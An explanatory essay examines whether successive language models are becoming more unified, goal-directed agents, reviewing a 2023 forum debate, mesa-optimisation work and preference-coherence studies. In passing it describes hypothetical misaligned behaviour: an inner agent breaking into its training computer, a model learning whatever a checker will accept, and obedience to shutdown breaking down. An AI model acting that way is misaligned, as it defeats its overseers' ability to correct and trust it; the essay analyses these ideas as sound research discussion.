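# Are successive frontier language models becoming more unified as single agents?

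## What it would mean for a language model to be one agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since about 2020, each generation of models has handled a wider range of tasks than the one before. According to a 2023 argument, models up to GPT-4 had become more general without becoming any more like one agent with its own goals.

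Generality here means the range of tasks a system can do. Unity means the degree to which one set of aims governs a system's behaviour across questions, contexts, time and copies. As a working definition, an agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) define an agent similarly, as a system that has preferences about future states, reasons about consequences, and behaves in ways that bring about the states it prefers. They acknowledge that the field has no well-established definition.

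### How a text predictor comes to act

To train a language model, developers start with a network whose weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, are random. They adjust the weights on large amounts of text so that the network gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such process from beginning to end. The models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, then another 50 or 100 billion to help them handle long documents. The result of this stage is called a base model.

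A base model can continue almost any document, and many documents describe people. Marks and colleagues show the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continuing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he is after the same job. In the continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference, which requires the network to keep track of two people with conflicting aims. Such characters are called personas, and a base model can enact a physician in one document and a conspiracy theorist in the next. Its output is therefore full of goal-directed behaviour, but the goals belong to whichever character it is enacting.

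Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The crudest method leaves the weights unchanged. Marks and colleagues recall that in 2021 researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that another helpful reply became the likely continuation. Developers now change the weights as well, which Ettinger and colleagues did in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it is given pairs of answers and trained towards the better one in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them (for example, by running the code or comparing the final number), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The finished model replies by default as the Assistant, a persona with a fairly steady manner and set of values. Marks and colleagues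 think of the Assistant as a character the network produces, and they leave open whether the network also has some goal-directedness of its own.

Developers can apply the same scoring to a whole stretch of work. In *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), the team's largest model acts in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. A verifier scores the outcome, and training favours the behaviour that succeeded. *Agent World Model* (2026) scores such tasks 1 if completed, 0.1 if partly completed and 0 if failed, and a malformed action ends the attempt at once with a score of −1. Feedback can be very sparse. In the settings that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) covers, it comes only after many turns of dialogue and many uses of tools.

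This training stage comes closest to the definition of an agent, because it selects actions by their outcomes. But the trained model doesn't necessarily aim at those outcomes, since a set of habits that happened to work on the training tasks would earn the same scores.

The model also needs ordinary software around it to act. The model writes a request, for example to run a command or open a web page. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next request. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a set limit.

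That a language model is a single file of weights is weak evidence that it is one agent, because the file may combine versions trained for different aims. In *K2-Horizon*, the team used reinforcement learning to train five separately rewarded versions of its largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer where appropriate. It then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes and kept most of what each version had gained.

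### Model, persona and instance

In everyday speech, "Claude" or "GPT" can mean a model, a persona or an instance. The model is the architecture together with its weights, a function that stays the same while people use it. The persona is the character the model enacts. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own conversation or task.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, count instances by conversation rather than by machine, because a company may route successive messages of one conversation to servers in different states, and one chip can process many conversations in parallel. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares such an instance to an online shopping cart, which persists for the shopper although no single machine holds it.

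The steps within an instance are extensively linked. As the model processes each token, it stores internal results that later steps use. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 per layer, in 80 layers, for each of 100 positions). If the conversation moves to another server, the new server normally rebuilds the stored results almost exactly from the transcript. Two instances in separate conversations have the same weights but no such links, and they affect each other only if a person or software passes messages between them.

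Philosophers disagree about which of these things, if any, we should attribute beliefs and desires to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, chooses a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin object that a conversation can pass from one model to another halfway through, and that the new model cannot use the old one's stored results, so they would count two minds there. They also take seriously candidates built on personas. We can measure unity without settling this dispute. But according to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects the model itself as the individual partly because its behaviour varies so wildly from context to context, and that variation is a fact about particular models that could change in a later generation.

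### Doing more things and having one set of aims

Suppose a company's translation service starts writing code as well. The service has become more general, but we can't infer anything about its aims from that. The company may have put a second model behind the same web address. Even if one model does both jobs, whatever makes it translate a contract faithfully into Polish may have no connection with whatever makes it write a tidy sorting routine, so the system may have no aim that spans the two.

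A system can also be highly unified with very little generality. Marks and colleagues mention that networks starting from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without learning from human games. A chess network of this kind can only play chess, and every move it makes serves the same end.

For a language model, "more unified" can mean at least six things.

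- Its choices fit together. A model that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C, with no cycles. This is preference coherence. When it holds throughout, a utility function, a numerical score that is higher for preferred outcomes, can sum up the choices.
- Its errors repeat. Say the right answer is 100. A model that answers 90 every time makes a consistent mistake. A model that answers 90 on half its attempts and 110 on the other half misses by as much each time, but its average is right and all its error comes from variation. Error incoherence is the share of error that comes from variation: 0 for the model stuck at 90, 1 for the model that swings.
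- It has one character across contexts. The same manner, values and claims about itself turn up whether the user wants a poem, a tax calculation or an argument.
- It holds a goal over time. Three hundred steps into a task, its actions still serve the goal it had at step one.
- It shares processing internally. The same machinery inside the network does the work across many tasks, instead of separate machinery for each.
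- Its instances have common aims. Copies at work on different tasks pull towards the same result, even where their instructions do not make them.

A system can have several of these properties and lack the rest. Suppose an airline runs a thousand instances of one model during a storm, each rebooking one stranded passenger. All of them are polite in the same way, rank flights by the same criteria and misread the same obscure fare code. Their choices, errors and character are uniform, but they have no common aim, because each works for its own passenger, and two of them will compete for the last seat to Oslo. If an instance also loses track of its passenger's deadline during a long exchange, it has failed to hold a goal over time, even though its manner hasn't changed. If the airline instead used models from four different companies and gave them all the single job of emptying the terminal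 by midnight, they would have a common aim but different characters.

A system can have some of these properties without having any aims. A program that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet will never produce a cycle of preferences, so its preference coherence is perfect. A stopped clock shows the same time at every reading, and its errors contain no random variation. Shared processing doesn't guarantee shared aims either. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which a single direction in a network's internal activity tracked the preferences of the helpful Assistant and also, when the model enacted an "evil" persona, that persona's opposing preferences.

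### What would count as a trend

Showing that models are becoming more unified requires applying the same measure to a series of models, with the same questions, scoring and settings. A single very consistent model from 2026 is not evidence of a trend. One setting that is easy to overlook is reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. If only the newer models in a comparison use it, the mode may explain the difference between them and the older ones. Ettinger and colleagues also warn that small models can score at chance on some tasks, with differences too slight to tell from noise. They pooled related tasks and dropped noisy ones to get a usable signal. Measures of unity have the same problem, because a model that cannot follow the question gives answers that look random whatever its aims are.

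Scale, meaning the size of a model and of its training, also has to be separated from generation and post-training. GPT-4 and a flagship model of 2026 differ in all three, so it isn't obvious which one causes a difference between them. Families of open models make the separation easier. The four middle models of *K2-Horizon*, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters (weights), were pre-trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, so they allow an unusually clean comparison of scale up to the end of pre-training. But the team adapted post-training to each model's size and gave the smaller ones an extra step to fix a tendency to fall into repetitive loops. A difference between the finished assistants could therefore come from size or from post-training.

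To isolate the effect of post-training, a researcher holds the base model fixed. Ettinger and colleagues released one base model with several descendants: one post-trained to reason at length, one to answer directly, and a set that went straight to reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) takes advantage of this, comparing base models with their finished versions and, for three of the bases, checking the model after each stage of post-training. Those models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters. Companies seldom release the base versions of their flagship models, so comparisons at the frontier mostly have to be made by the companies themselves. Marks and colleagues made one with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the finished model favoured coin-flip results that led to tasks it preferred, while the base model stayed near even odds. This is good evidence about post-training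 in a single model, but it is not yet evidence about whether later models show more of the effect.

Even the distinction between base models and assistants is less clear than it was. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and written-out reasoning in the later part of base training, and the K2 Team included records of agents at work, already in chat format. Newer training text also contains much more about earlier chatbots. These changes alone may make a recent base model resemble an assistant more than an older one did, regardless of its size.

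The hardest requirement is to show that a measure of unity does not simply track competence. Marks and colleagues compare an AI assistant's mistakes to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have meant the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have been using the number for something else, such as a coded message. Marks and colleagues attribute most of the odd mistakes of AI assistants to limited ability or deliberate characterisation, not to a hidden purpose. An inconsistent answer is open to the same range of explanations. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that the statement was correct, replied that it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed itself. They guess that the model was trying and failing to reconcile two expectations of the Assistant, that it says "no" to simple yes-or-no questions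 about arithmetic and that it knows arithmetic. If the next model gets this right, its choices and answers will fit together better even if its aims have not changed.

A study can guard against this by comparing equally accurate models, or by using only questions that every model in the series answers reliably, and then checking whether the measure still changes. It should also allow for competence having the opposite effect. A model that follows instructions better can play a wider range of characters on request, some with opposed aims, so it could look less unified than its predecessor on a test of whether character stays consistent across contexts.

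## The 2023 argument that GPT-4 was more general but no more of an agent

The claim that language models had become more general without becoming more like agents comes from a comment under Zack Davis's short play *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023). In the play, two characters argue about what GPT-4 implies for the safety of more advanced AI. Doomimir expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to pursue goals of its own. Simplicia is more hopeful and shows him a conversation in which GPT-4, playing an AI assistant, agrees to let its user shut it down and adjust its goals.

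Doomimir replies that a captured alien could learn to play an obedient character on stage without becoming obedient, so her performance wouldn't tell you what she would do if she became much more intelligent. Simplicia points out that the alien had goals before she learned any lines, whereas training a neural network means fitting a curve to data. But Simplicia grants that a superintelligence would eventually have a utility function, and that its obedience should break down at some point on the way there.

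The commenter thought that Simplicia had conceded too much. The commenter was probably nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who had objected to a paper on learned optimisation, because later in the thread the commenter mentions having made such an objection.

### The argument from the training objective

Doomimir's comparison relies on his assumption that GPT-4 contains an inner agent, or "homunculus", with goals separate from those of the characters in the text. The commenter saw no evidence of one in any language model, and no trend towards one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each model was more intelligent than the last, but the commenter thought the extra intelligence went directly into predicting text, "without the middleman", and saw no particular reason to think it served an inner agent that predicted text as a means to some other goal.

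This fits the way developers train base models. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, the training loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

The actual next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9. The earlier tokens in each term come from the document, not the model, so the model can't improve its score by steering the text towards something easier to predict. In the play, Simplicia makes the related point that a system that wanted easy predictions might seize control of its own input and fill it with repetitive text, but training on prediction hasn't produced models that do this.

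The commenter concluded that a more intelligent model could still have no wants, since the loss doesn't require the model to be an agent. On this view, the theorems behind Simplicia's concession are irrelevant. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that if someone can compare any two gambles, has no cycles in their preferences, and meets two further conditions, then there is a utility function such that they always prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem assumes these preferences and does not show that every intelligent system has them. According to the commenter, GPT-4 was neither more nor less coherent than GPT-2, because as far as anyone knew neither model contained anything that could be coherent or incoherent.

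The argument from the loss is strong for models trained only on prediction, but the claim about the trend is much weaker. The commenter describes no test that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 all took, so "no trend observed" could mean that nobody had looked closely. The claim about the trend also fits badly with the claim about coherence, because if the notion of coherence doesn't apply to language models, no measurement could have revealed a trend, and the failure to see one isn't evidence. If the notion does apply, somebody has to measure coherence to find out whether there is a trend, as researchers have since done for models' choices and errors.

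Another reader objected that GPT-4 had only said it would agree to a shutdown in the play, when nobody was actually shutting it down. A better test would tell a system that plans and acts, through its usual channel for observations, that the user is about to switch it off, and then look at what it plans and does. A third reader thought that answers and actions might correlate well, as they do in people, and suggested measuring the correlation. The caution about relying on what a model says also applies to the commenter's argument, because a model that expresses no wants in conversation might still behave differently when given a task.

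### GPT-1000 and the perfect predictor

The commenter posed two thought experiments to Davis's characters. The first involves GPT-1000, a hypothetical base model so far beyond human ability that it can reverse hash functions, which turn a text into a short code that is practically impossible to turn back. The commenter asked whether GPT-1000 would be more of an agent than the GPT-4 base model, and if so, why. The second involves a model with the lowest possible loss, which gives exactly the probabilities with which human writing would continue from any opening. The commenter asked whether this model would behave as if it had an agent inside, and more so than GPT-4 or GPT-1000.

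If q is the true probability distribution and p is the model's, the average loss is H(q) + D(q‖p). The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second measures how far p is from q, and it is zero only when they are equal. Suppose that in some context people write "bread" 70% of the time and "milk" 30%. If a model's own goals lead it to favor "milk" and give each word 50%, its average loss in that context is 0.08 nats above the minimum. An inner agent could therefore reach the minimum only if its own goals never affected its predictions on this kind of text.

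Like any base model, the perfect predictor would still enact whichever character a document called for. It should have less of a single character across contexts than a cruder model that writes in one bland blend of its authors' voices. Better prediction alone therefore makes a base model's behaviour less unified in this sense.

This result has two limits. It concerns only the output, and two systems with identical output can work differently inside. It also covers only the kind of text that people write. The loss hardly constrains what the model does with a prompt unlike anything in human writing, and these are the cases that worry Doomimir. Simplicia answers him with a small network that learned addition modulo 59 (arithmetic on a clock with 59 hours). It trained on 80% of the possible sums and got the rest right, although countless wrong rules would have fitted the training sums equally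 well. This is encouraging evidence that networks tend to learn the natural pattern, but it may not apply to prompts from outside human experience, which, unlike sums, may have no right answer.

GPT-1000 is a harder case because it is an imperfect predictor and its behaviour depends on how it makes its predictions. Still, the commenter reasonably puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects an agent to appear between GPT-4 and GPT-1000 and then have no visible effect in the perfect predictor, since they need to explain what that agent would be doing.

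### The replies

One reader's reply tried to meet this burden with a text-prediction problem that seems to call for action. Someone writes that they have made up a password, gives its hash, and asks for a plausible guess at the password. The reader argued that to predict the next words well, you should search for a string that produces the hash or pay the writer $5 to reveal the password. A human could do either. The reader concluded that if GPT models never discover such strategies, they will not reach human level by prediction alone, so agency must be a normal part of human-level intelligence.

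The commenter answered that the model has no opportunity to do any of this, because it must give its probabilities for the next token immediately and nothing in its training resembles a side channel for gathering information first. The other reader replied that this was the point. A GPT model given the prompt directly will fail, a human who can act before answering will probably succeed, and a strong enough language model inside software that lets it act might succeed too.

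Both readers are right, the commenter about how base models are trained and the other about what many tasks require. Developers have since given models the opportunity that was missing, by letting them write out intermediate reasoning and use tools before they answer. But the example shows only that it helps to pursue a goal within one task, not that it helps to have the same goal across many tasks.

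Another reply drew on evidence that transformers, the type of network behind these models, learn to optimise. The reader cited a newer paper, but an earlier one shows the idea more simply. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) studies small transformers that predict a number from examples in the prompt. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and the new input is 3, one method is to look for a multiplier w that fits the examples, starting at w = 0 and adjusting it to reduce the squared error. With a step size of 0.2, one step gives w = 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2, so the prediction is 6. You can get the same answer without computing w, by multiplying the new input by each example's input and using the products to weight the examples' outputs: 0.2 × (3×1×2 + 3×2×4) = 6.

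A simplified form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions, can compute this weighted sum. The paper proves the equivalence for a single layer with suitably chosen weights. When its researchers trained transformers on simple problems of this sort, the networks either behaved much like the step-by-step method or learned the same weights used in the proof. The paper therefore calls them mesa-optimizers, meaning that one optimisation process, training, has produced a network that itself optimises something.

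People disagree about how much this means. *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about the result, quotes both a reader who took it as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers are real and nostalgebraist's reply that calling such a thing an optimizer is vacuous. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* asks how a GPT model would work out what to optimise from a prompt in ordinary language, and whether it would do so for every prompt. The small networks do show that a model trained on prediction can contain something that deserves to be called optimisation. But they optimise the fit to the examples at hand. The multiplier is 2 in one prompt and may be −7 in the next, and neither calculation is about a state of the world that the network prefers. The reader who raised the objection had already noted that agency might require the optimisation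 to be directed at something outside the optimizer.

A third reply is that no real model can calculate the exact probabilities of human text, so it has to use shortcuts, and an agent inside the model might be as good a shortcut as any. The same reader also argued that a predictor gains a lot from being coherent. The commenter answered that language models calculate probabilities whether or not these are the true ones. That is correct but doesn't address the reader's question, which was how models calculate them.

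A better answer is that prediction rewards coherent beliefs, which are different from coherent preferences. A weather model predicts better if its probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 100%, but this doesn't give it a preference for either outcome. A model of what people want is also a useful shortcut for predicting what they write, but it gives the network a representation of many people's goals and no obvious reason to adopt one set as its own. The shortcut argument therefore shows that an inner agent is possible, but not that one is likely.

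In the most worrying reply, a hypothetical model has a secret inner agent that finds a flaw in the computer it is training on and reads the text it is meant to predict. This would give the model a nearly perfect score, and so a lower loss. But training improves a network by small adjustments, each of which has to help with the current predictions, and the reply includes no explanation of how a half-developed ability to break into the computer would help. Like the shortcut argument, the reply rests on a possibility that the loss doesn't rule out, with no evidence that any model has taken that route.

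### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler had made a related argument for years. In a 2019 book-length report, he proposed that general intelligence could come from a flexible collection of AI services, including the service of developing new ones, with no single agent in charge. He noted that such a collection need not have a utility function. Competing providers of translation and legal advice, for example, don't form one agent with one set of preferences, however capable each is.

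Drexler had expected specialised systems for specialised services, but in a July 2023 update he acknowledged that one general technology was providing translation, summaries, medical answers and code. He thought this still supported his main point, since a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role by further training or by a prompt. The commenter denied that there was an agent inside the model, whereas Drexler was concerned with how people could organise capable systems, and his view would hold even if some of the components turned out to be agents.

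He also wrote that, in his experience, the base version of GPT-4 drifted rapidly away from any persona within a single text, and was more likely to produce something like an internet message board than the behaviour of one person. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4 had a preferred persona. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but the base model's drift is what we would expect from the perfect-predictor argument, given a model trained on the writing of millions of people.

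Drexler was far from certain that the future would consist of services. He conceded that language models made general agentic systems look more directly achievable than he had thought, and that they weakened his earlier argument that combining so many functions in one system would be too complex. He still saw little value in building general agents, but thought people would probably build them anyway. He also warned that a model without goals can easily play the role of an AI system that has them, and in effect become one by doing so. A collection of services could therefore contain dangerous agents without being a single agent itself.

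### Models trained by reward

The 2023 argument is about scaling up base models, but the GPT-4 that most people used had already been through post-training. One commenter on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* remarked that learning from human ratings seemed to bring out a dominant personality. Another doubted that GPT-style methods would lead to the agents described in earlier theory, but expected developers to build them by other means because doing so looked so profitable.

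Reinforcement learning on long tasks makes the training score depend on the consequences of what the model writes, so the premise that the score ignores them no longer holds. The checker scores the outcome of a whole attempt, so a command at step 3 can become more likely because a program passed its tests at step 300. Steering towards a later result can therefore improve the score, which it doesn't do for a base model. We can no longer argue from the training objective that models trained this way are under no pressure towards agency.

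Training on many tasks need not push a model towards being a single agent. Developers give each task its own checker and try to raise the average score. The prompt identifies the task, so a model that does as well as possible on each task separately also has the highest possible average. Suppose one task rewards writing a program that resists attack and another rewards breaking into such programs. A model can excel at both by defending or attacking as instructed, without an aim that covers the two. Even a single criterion may not produce a single aim. Doomimir points out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success alone, yet left them with a taste for food and sex and no representation of the criterion itself. He means this as a warning that AI systems will end up with the wrong goals, but it is also an example of one criterion producing several separate drives.

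On the other hand, a network has a limited number of weights, and one routine that works on every task may be easier to learn than a thousand separate habits. One such routine might be to work out what the checker will accept and produce it. A model that applied this routine everywhere would have something close to a single aim, and training on more tasks could strengthen it. The average score is compatible with either one general routine or many separate habits, so we can't predict from the training objective which a model will learn.

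Developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning to ever smarter models, and *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* informally describes the results as really nice and somewhat naive, whereas the classic story predicted optimizers with arbitrary goals. If the description is accurate, it is evidence against one particular kind of unified agent. But a model could be nice because it has a single set of kind aims, or because it learned separate habits of agreeableness in coding, conversation and research, and the two would look much the same to a user.

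## Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

One way to test whether a model has a single set of aims or a collection of separate habits is to ask it to make thousands of choices and measure how consistent they are. If one set of values produces the answers, the model's choices between money and endangered species should fit with its choices between each of them and a tax cut, a consistency that separate habits would not guarantee.

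*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that preference coherence rises steeply with capability, but *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found no such rise among newer models. The two studies used different tests, and on each test something else can look like coherence or the lack of it.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. Some involve the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others involve the wider world, such as global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. The main text lists 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, but the appendix lists 28 open ones. All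 were chat models, so they had already gone through post-training.

Models don't always give the same answer twice. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked most questions ten times, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often each outcome won. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard way to get a utility function from choices that vary. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. The curve has a mean μ and a variance σ², which measures its width. A choice between x and y works like one random draw from each curve, with the higher draw winning, so the probability of choosing x is

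P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The denominator is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the model chooses x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If both variances rise to 2, the denominator doubles and the probability falls to Φ(0.5), or about 69%, although x still has the higher mean.

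Software searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices. It can't fit them well if they are full of cycles. If a model reliably picked the kayak over a horse, the horse over an apartment and the apartment over the kayak, the kayak's mean would have to be both above and below the apartment's. Mazeika and colleagues also checked the fitted utilities against choices they had left out of the fitting. This is a real test, since nobody could predict the answers of a model that chose at random. But the left-out choices were new pairings of outcomes already on the list, so we can't infer from a good score how the model would treat an outcome that isn't on it.

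### The rise with capability

Mazeika and colleagues compared models by their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Cycles became rarer as accuracy rose, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed one. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible results of three flips are cycles. The fitted utilities also predicted the left-out choices more accurately in more capable models.

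The same trend appeared with gambles. If two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 0, a 50–50 gamble between them should have a utility of 1. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare gambles with ordinary outcomes, estimated each gamble's utility from the answers, and measured how far it was from the average utility of the gamble's outcomes, weighted by probability. The gap was smaller in more capable models, including when the question gave no probabilities and the model had to supply its own. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average over the individual candidates.

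They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire, and compared the answers with the utilities they had fitted to the model's forced choices. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, while smaller models did so less often. Finally, they trained linear formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and these worked better in larger models.

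These results count against the 2023 commenter's view that GPT-4 contained nothing that could be coherent or incoherent. In chat models, at least, one ranking can predict many separate choices, and it extends to gambles and partly to free answers. Mazeika and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't weaken the argument about those.

Mazeika and colleagues write that coherence emerges with scale, but their charts mostly show that it correlates with exam scores. The charts also don't isolate the effect of size. The models range from Llama 2, released in 2023, to Llama 3.3, released at the end of 2024. Both come in a version with 70 billion parameters, and the newer one is much more capable for reasons unrelated to its parameter count.

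The fall in cycles partly reflects more decisive choices. Two models could both rank A above B and B above C but differ in how firmly they choose. Suppose the first picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 70% of the time, while the second makes the same choices 90%, 90% and 97% of the time. If we sample one answer for each pair, the first model produces a cycle 22% of the time and the second 3% of the time. Cycles can therefore become less common because choices are firmer, even if the underlying ranking is no more coherent.

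Firmer choices may in turn reflect a better grasp of the question. Some models answer A whichever outcome comes first. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so they count this 50–50 split as indifference. Their best example is GPT-4o's choice between a car and a sum of money. In both orders, it chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, but when the sum was $3,000 it answered A both times. This pattern makes sense if GPT-4o values the car at roughly $3,000 and answers A when it has no preference. They also found that averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices in many models.

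The explanation is convincing for GPT-4o. But a small model that always answers A because it hasn't followed the question would produce the same 50–50 record. Order effects become rarer in larger models, so some of their greater decisiveness could come from being better at comparing two sentences. Repeating the car test on the smallest models would help distinguish indifference from confusion, because an indifferent model should change its answer when the sum becomes large enough.

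Larger models may also be more consistent partly because they know better what people consider good. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. A model that knows what people consider good, for example that almost anyone would rank a fall in global poverty above a free kayak, can answer accordingly and be coherent without wanting any of the outcomes. It can also do this for several value systems. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as Bernie Sanders and then as Donald Trump, the two sets of utilities had a correlation of only 0.13, so a coherent ranking may belong to the persona and not to the model.

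### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

Ajayi and colleagues start from the objection that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of preferences, so they wanted to know whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and turned each into a seven-step ladder, with the original statement at step 4, three worse versions below it and three better versions above. For example, a ladder about a recession could run from a collapse at step 1 to a brief dip at step 7. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised 35 of them, and another model, GPT-5.5, audited all 146. One hundred ladders passed the audit, which required GPT-5.5 to recover the intended order exactly from a shuffled list and included two other checks.

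Ajayi and colleagues then compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements. Each comparison took 20 trials, ten in each order, and gave a win rate for that step. One ladder and one comparison statement therefore produce a curve of seven win rates, and each model produces 3,000 curves. A curve is strictly monotonic, in their terms, if it never falls:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

They give (0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75, 0.90) as an example of a curve that fails, because the model chose step 5 slightly less often than step 4. (The numbers are only illustrative, since a win rate over 20 trials normally moves in steps of 0.05.) A model's score is the percentage of its curves that never fall.

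Across ten models in 16 configurations, scores averaged 59.5% and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. Six of the models ran both with and without reasoning mode.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |

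In the GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model scored highest both with and without reasoning, and the smallest model with reasoning on beat the largest with reasoning off. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not appear to come from capability, and that reasoning contributes more than size. They suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one.

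When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two steps of one ladder directly, the models picked the higher step about 97% of the time on average, so the failures don't come from confusion about which step is better. A model can therefore prefer step 5 to step 4 when it sees them together, yet choose step 4 more often when each is paired with an unrelated statement about the minimum wage. Mazeika's test could easily miss this kind of inconsistency because its fixed list of 500 outcomes contains few such close variants.

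### What the ladder scores measure

A flat curve passes the test for strict monotonicity because it never falls. A program that always answers A, without reading the statements, would therefore get a perfect score. Half the trials put the ladder statement first, so the program would choose it exactly half the time at every step, and all 3,000 curves would be flat at 0.50.

Opus 4.6, which scored highest with reasoning on, had relatively flat curves. Ajayi and colleagues also ran a statistical test for an upward trend across the seven steps, and found one in only 58.0% of the curves for Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, the lowest share of any configuration. Since 80.1% of its curves passed the strict test, at least 22% passed without a detectable upward trend. By contrast, GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning off had an upward trend in 86.1% of its curves, but only 25.3% passed the strict test, so at least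 61% trended upward and still failed.

Flat curves are not necessarily a fault. If the comparison statement describes the end of a war, every version of a pay rise should lose to it, and a model that always chooses peace is being consistent. But a model whose preferences between unrelated topics are this lopsided has fewer chances to fail than a model whose preferences are closer. A fairer comparison would count only the curves that cross from mostly losing to mostly winning, or use only ladders where the models' curves are equally steep.

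The strict test is also more demanding than the Thurstonian model. Suppose the comparison statement's utility has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Step 4 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, so it wins 84% of the time. Step 5 has a higher mean, 1.1, but also a higher variance, 1.5, so it wins Φ(1.1/√2), or about 78% of the time. Because the win rate falls, the strict test records a failure, even though a Thurstonian utility function describes these choices exactly and ranks the steps in the right order. A model could therefore meet Mazeika's standard of coherence and fail Ajayi's.

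The models' preferences look much more orderly on other measures from the same experiment. The best-fitting curve that moves in only one direction explained 93% of the variation in win rates on average, so most dips were small. Ajayi and colleagues also used a ladder's step numbers to predict choices they had held back. Given one trial that the ladder statement won and one that it lost, the prediction gave the won trial a higher probability of winning 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the step numbers. The models' preferences therefore generalise to new versions of an outcome in their broad direction, but not in the details.

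The base version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1%, and the finished version scored 79.5%. This comparison could best separate the effects of post-training from those of pre-training, but it is unusable until someone scores both versions the same way. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to the two answers, not by counting its replies. A fall from 0.503 to 0.502 therefore counts as a failure, though it would normally vanish in a count of 20 replies. The base model also had one of the best one-directional fits, at 96%. Ajayi and colleagues attribute this in an appendix to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but 87.4% of the base model's curves trended upward, which contradicts that explanation.

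The large gains from reasoning in the GPT-5.4 family did not extend to every model. Reasoning added between 17 and 33 points in that family, but only 4 for Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 lost almost 9. Part of the gain for GPT-5.4 may come from flatter curves, since all three sizes showed an upward trend less often with reasoning on. For the Standard size, the share with an upward trend fell from 77.2% to 66.3%.

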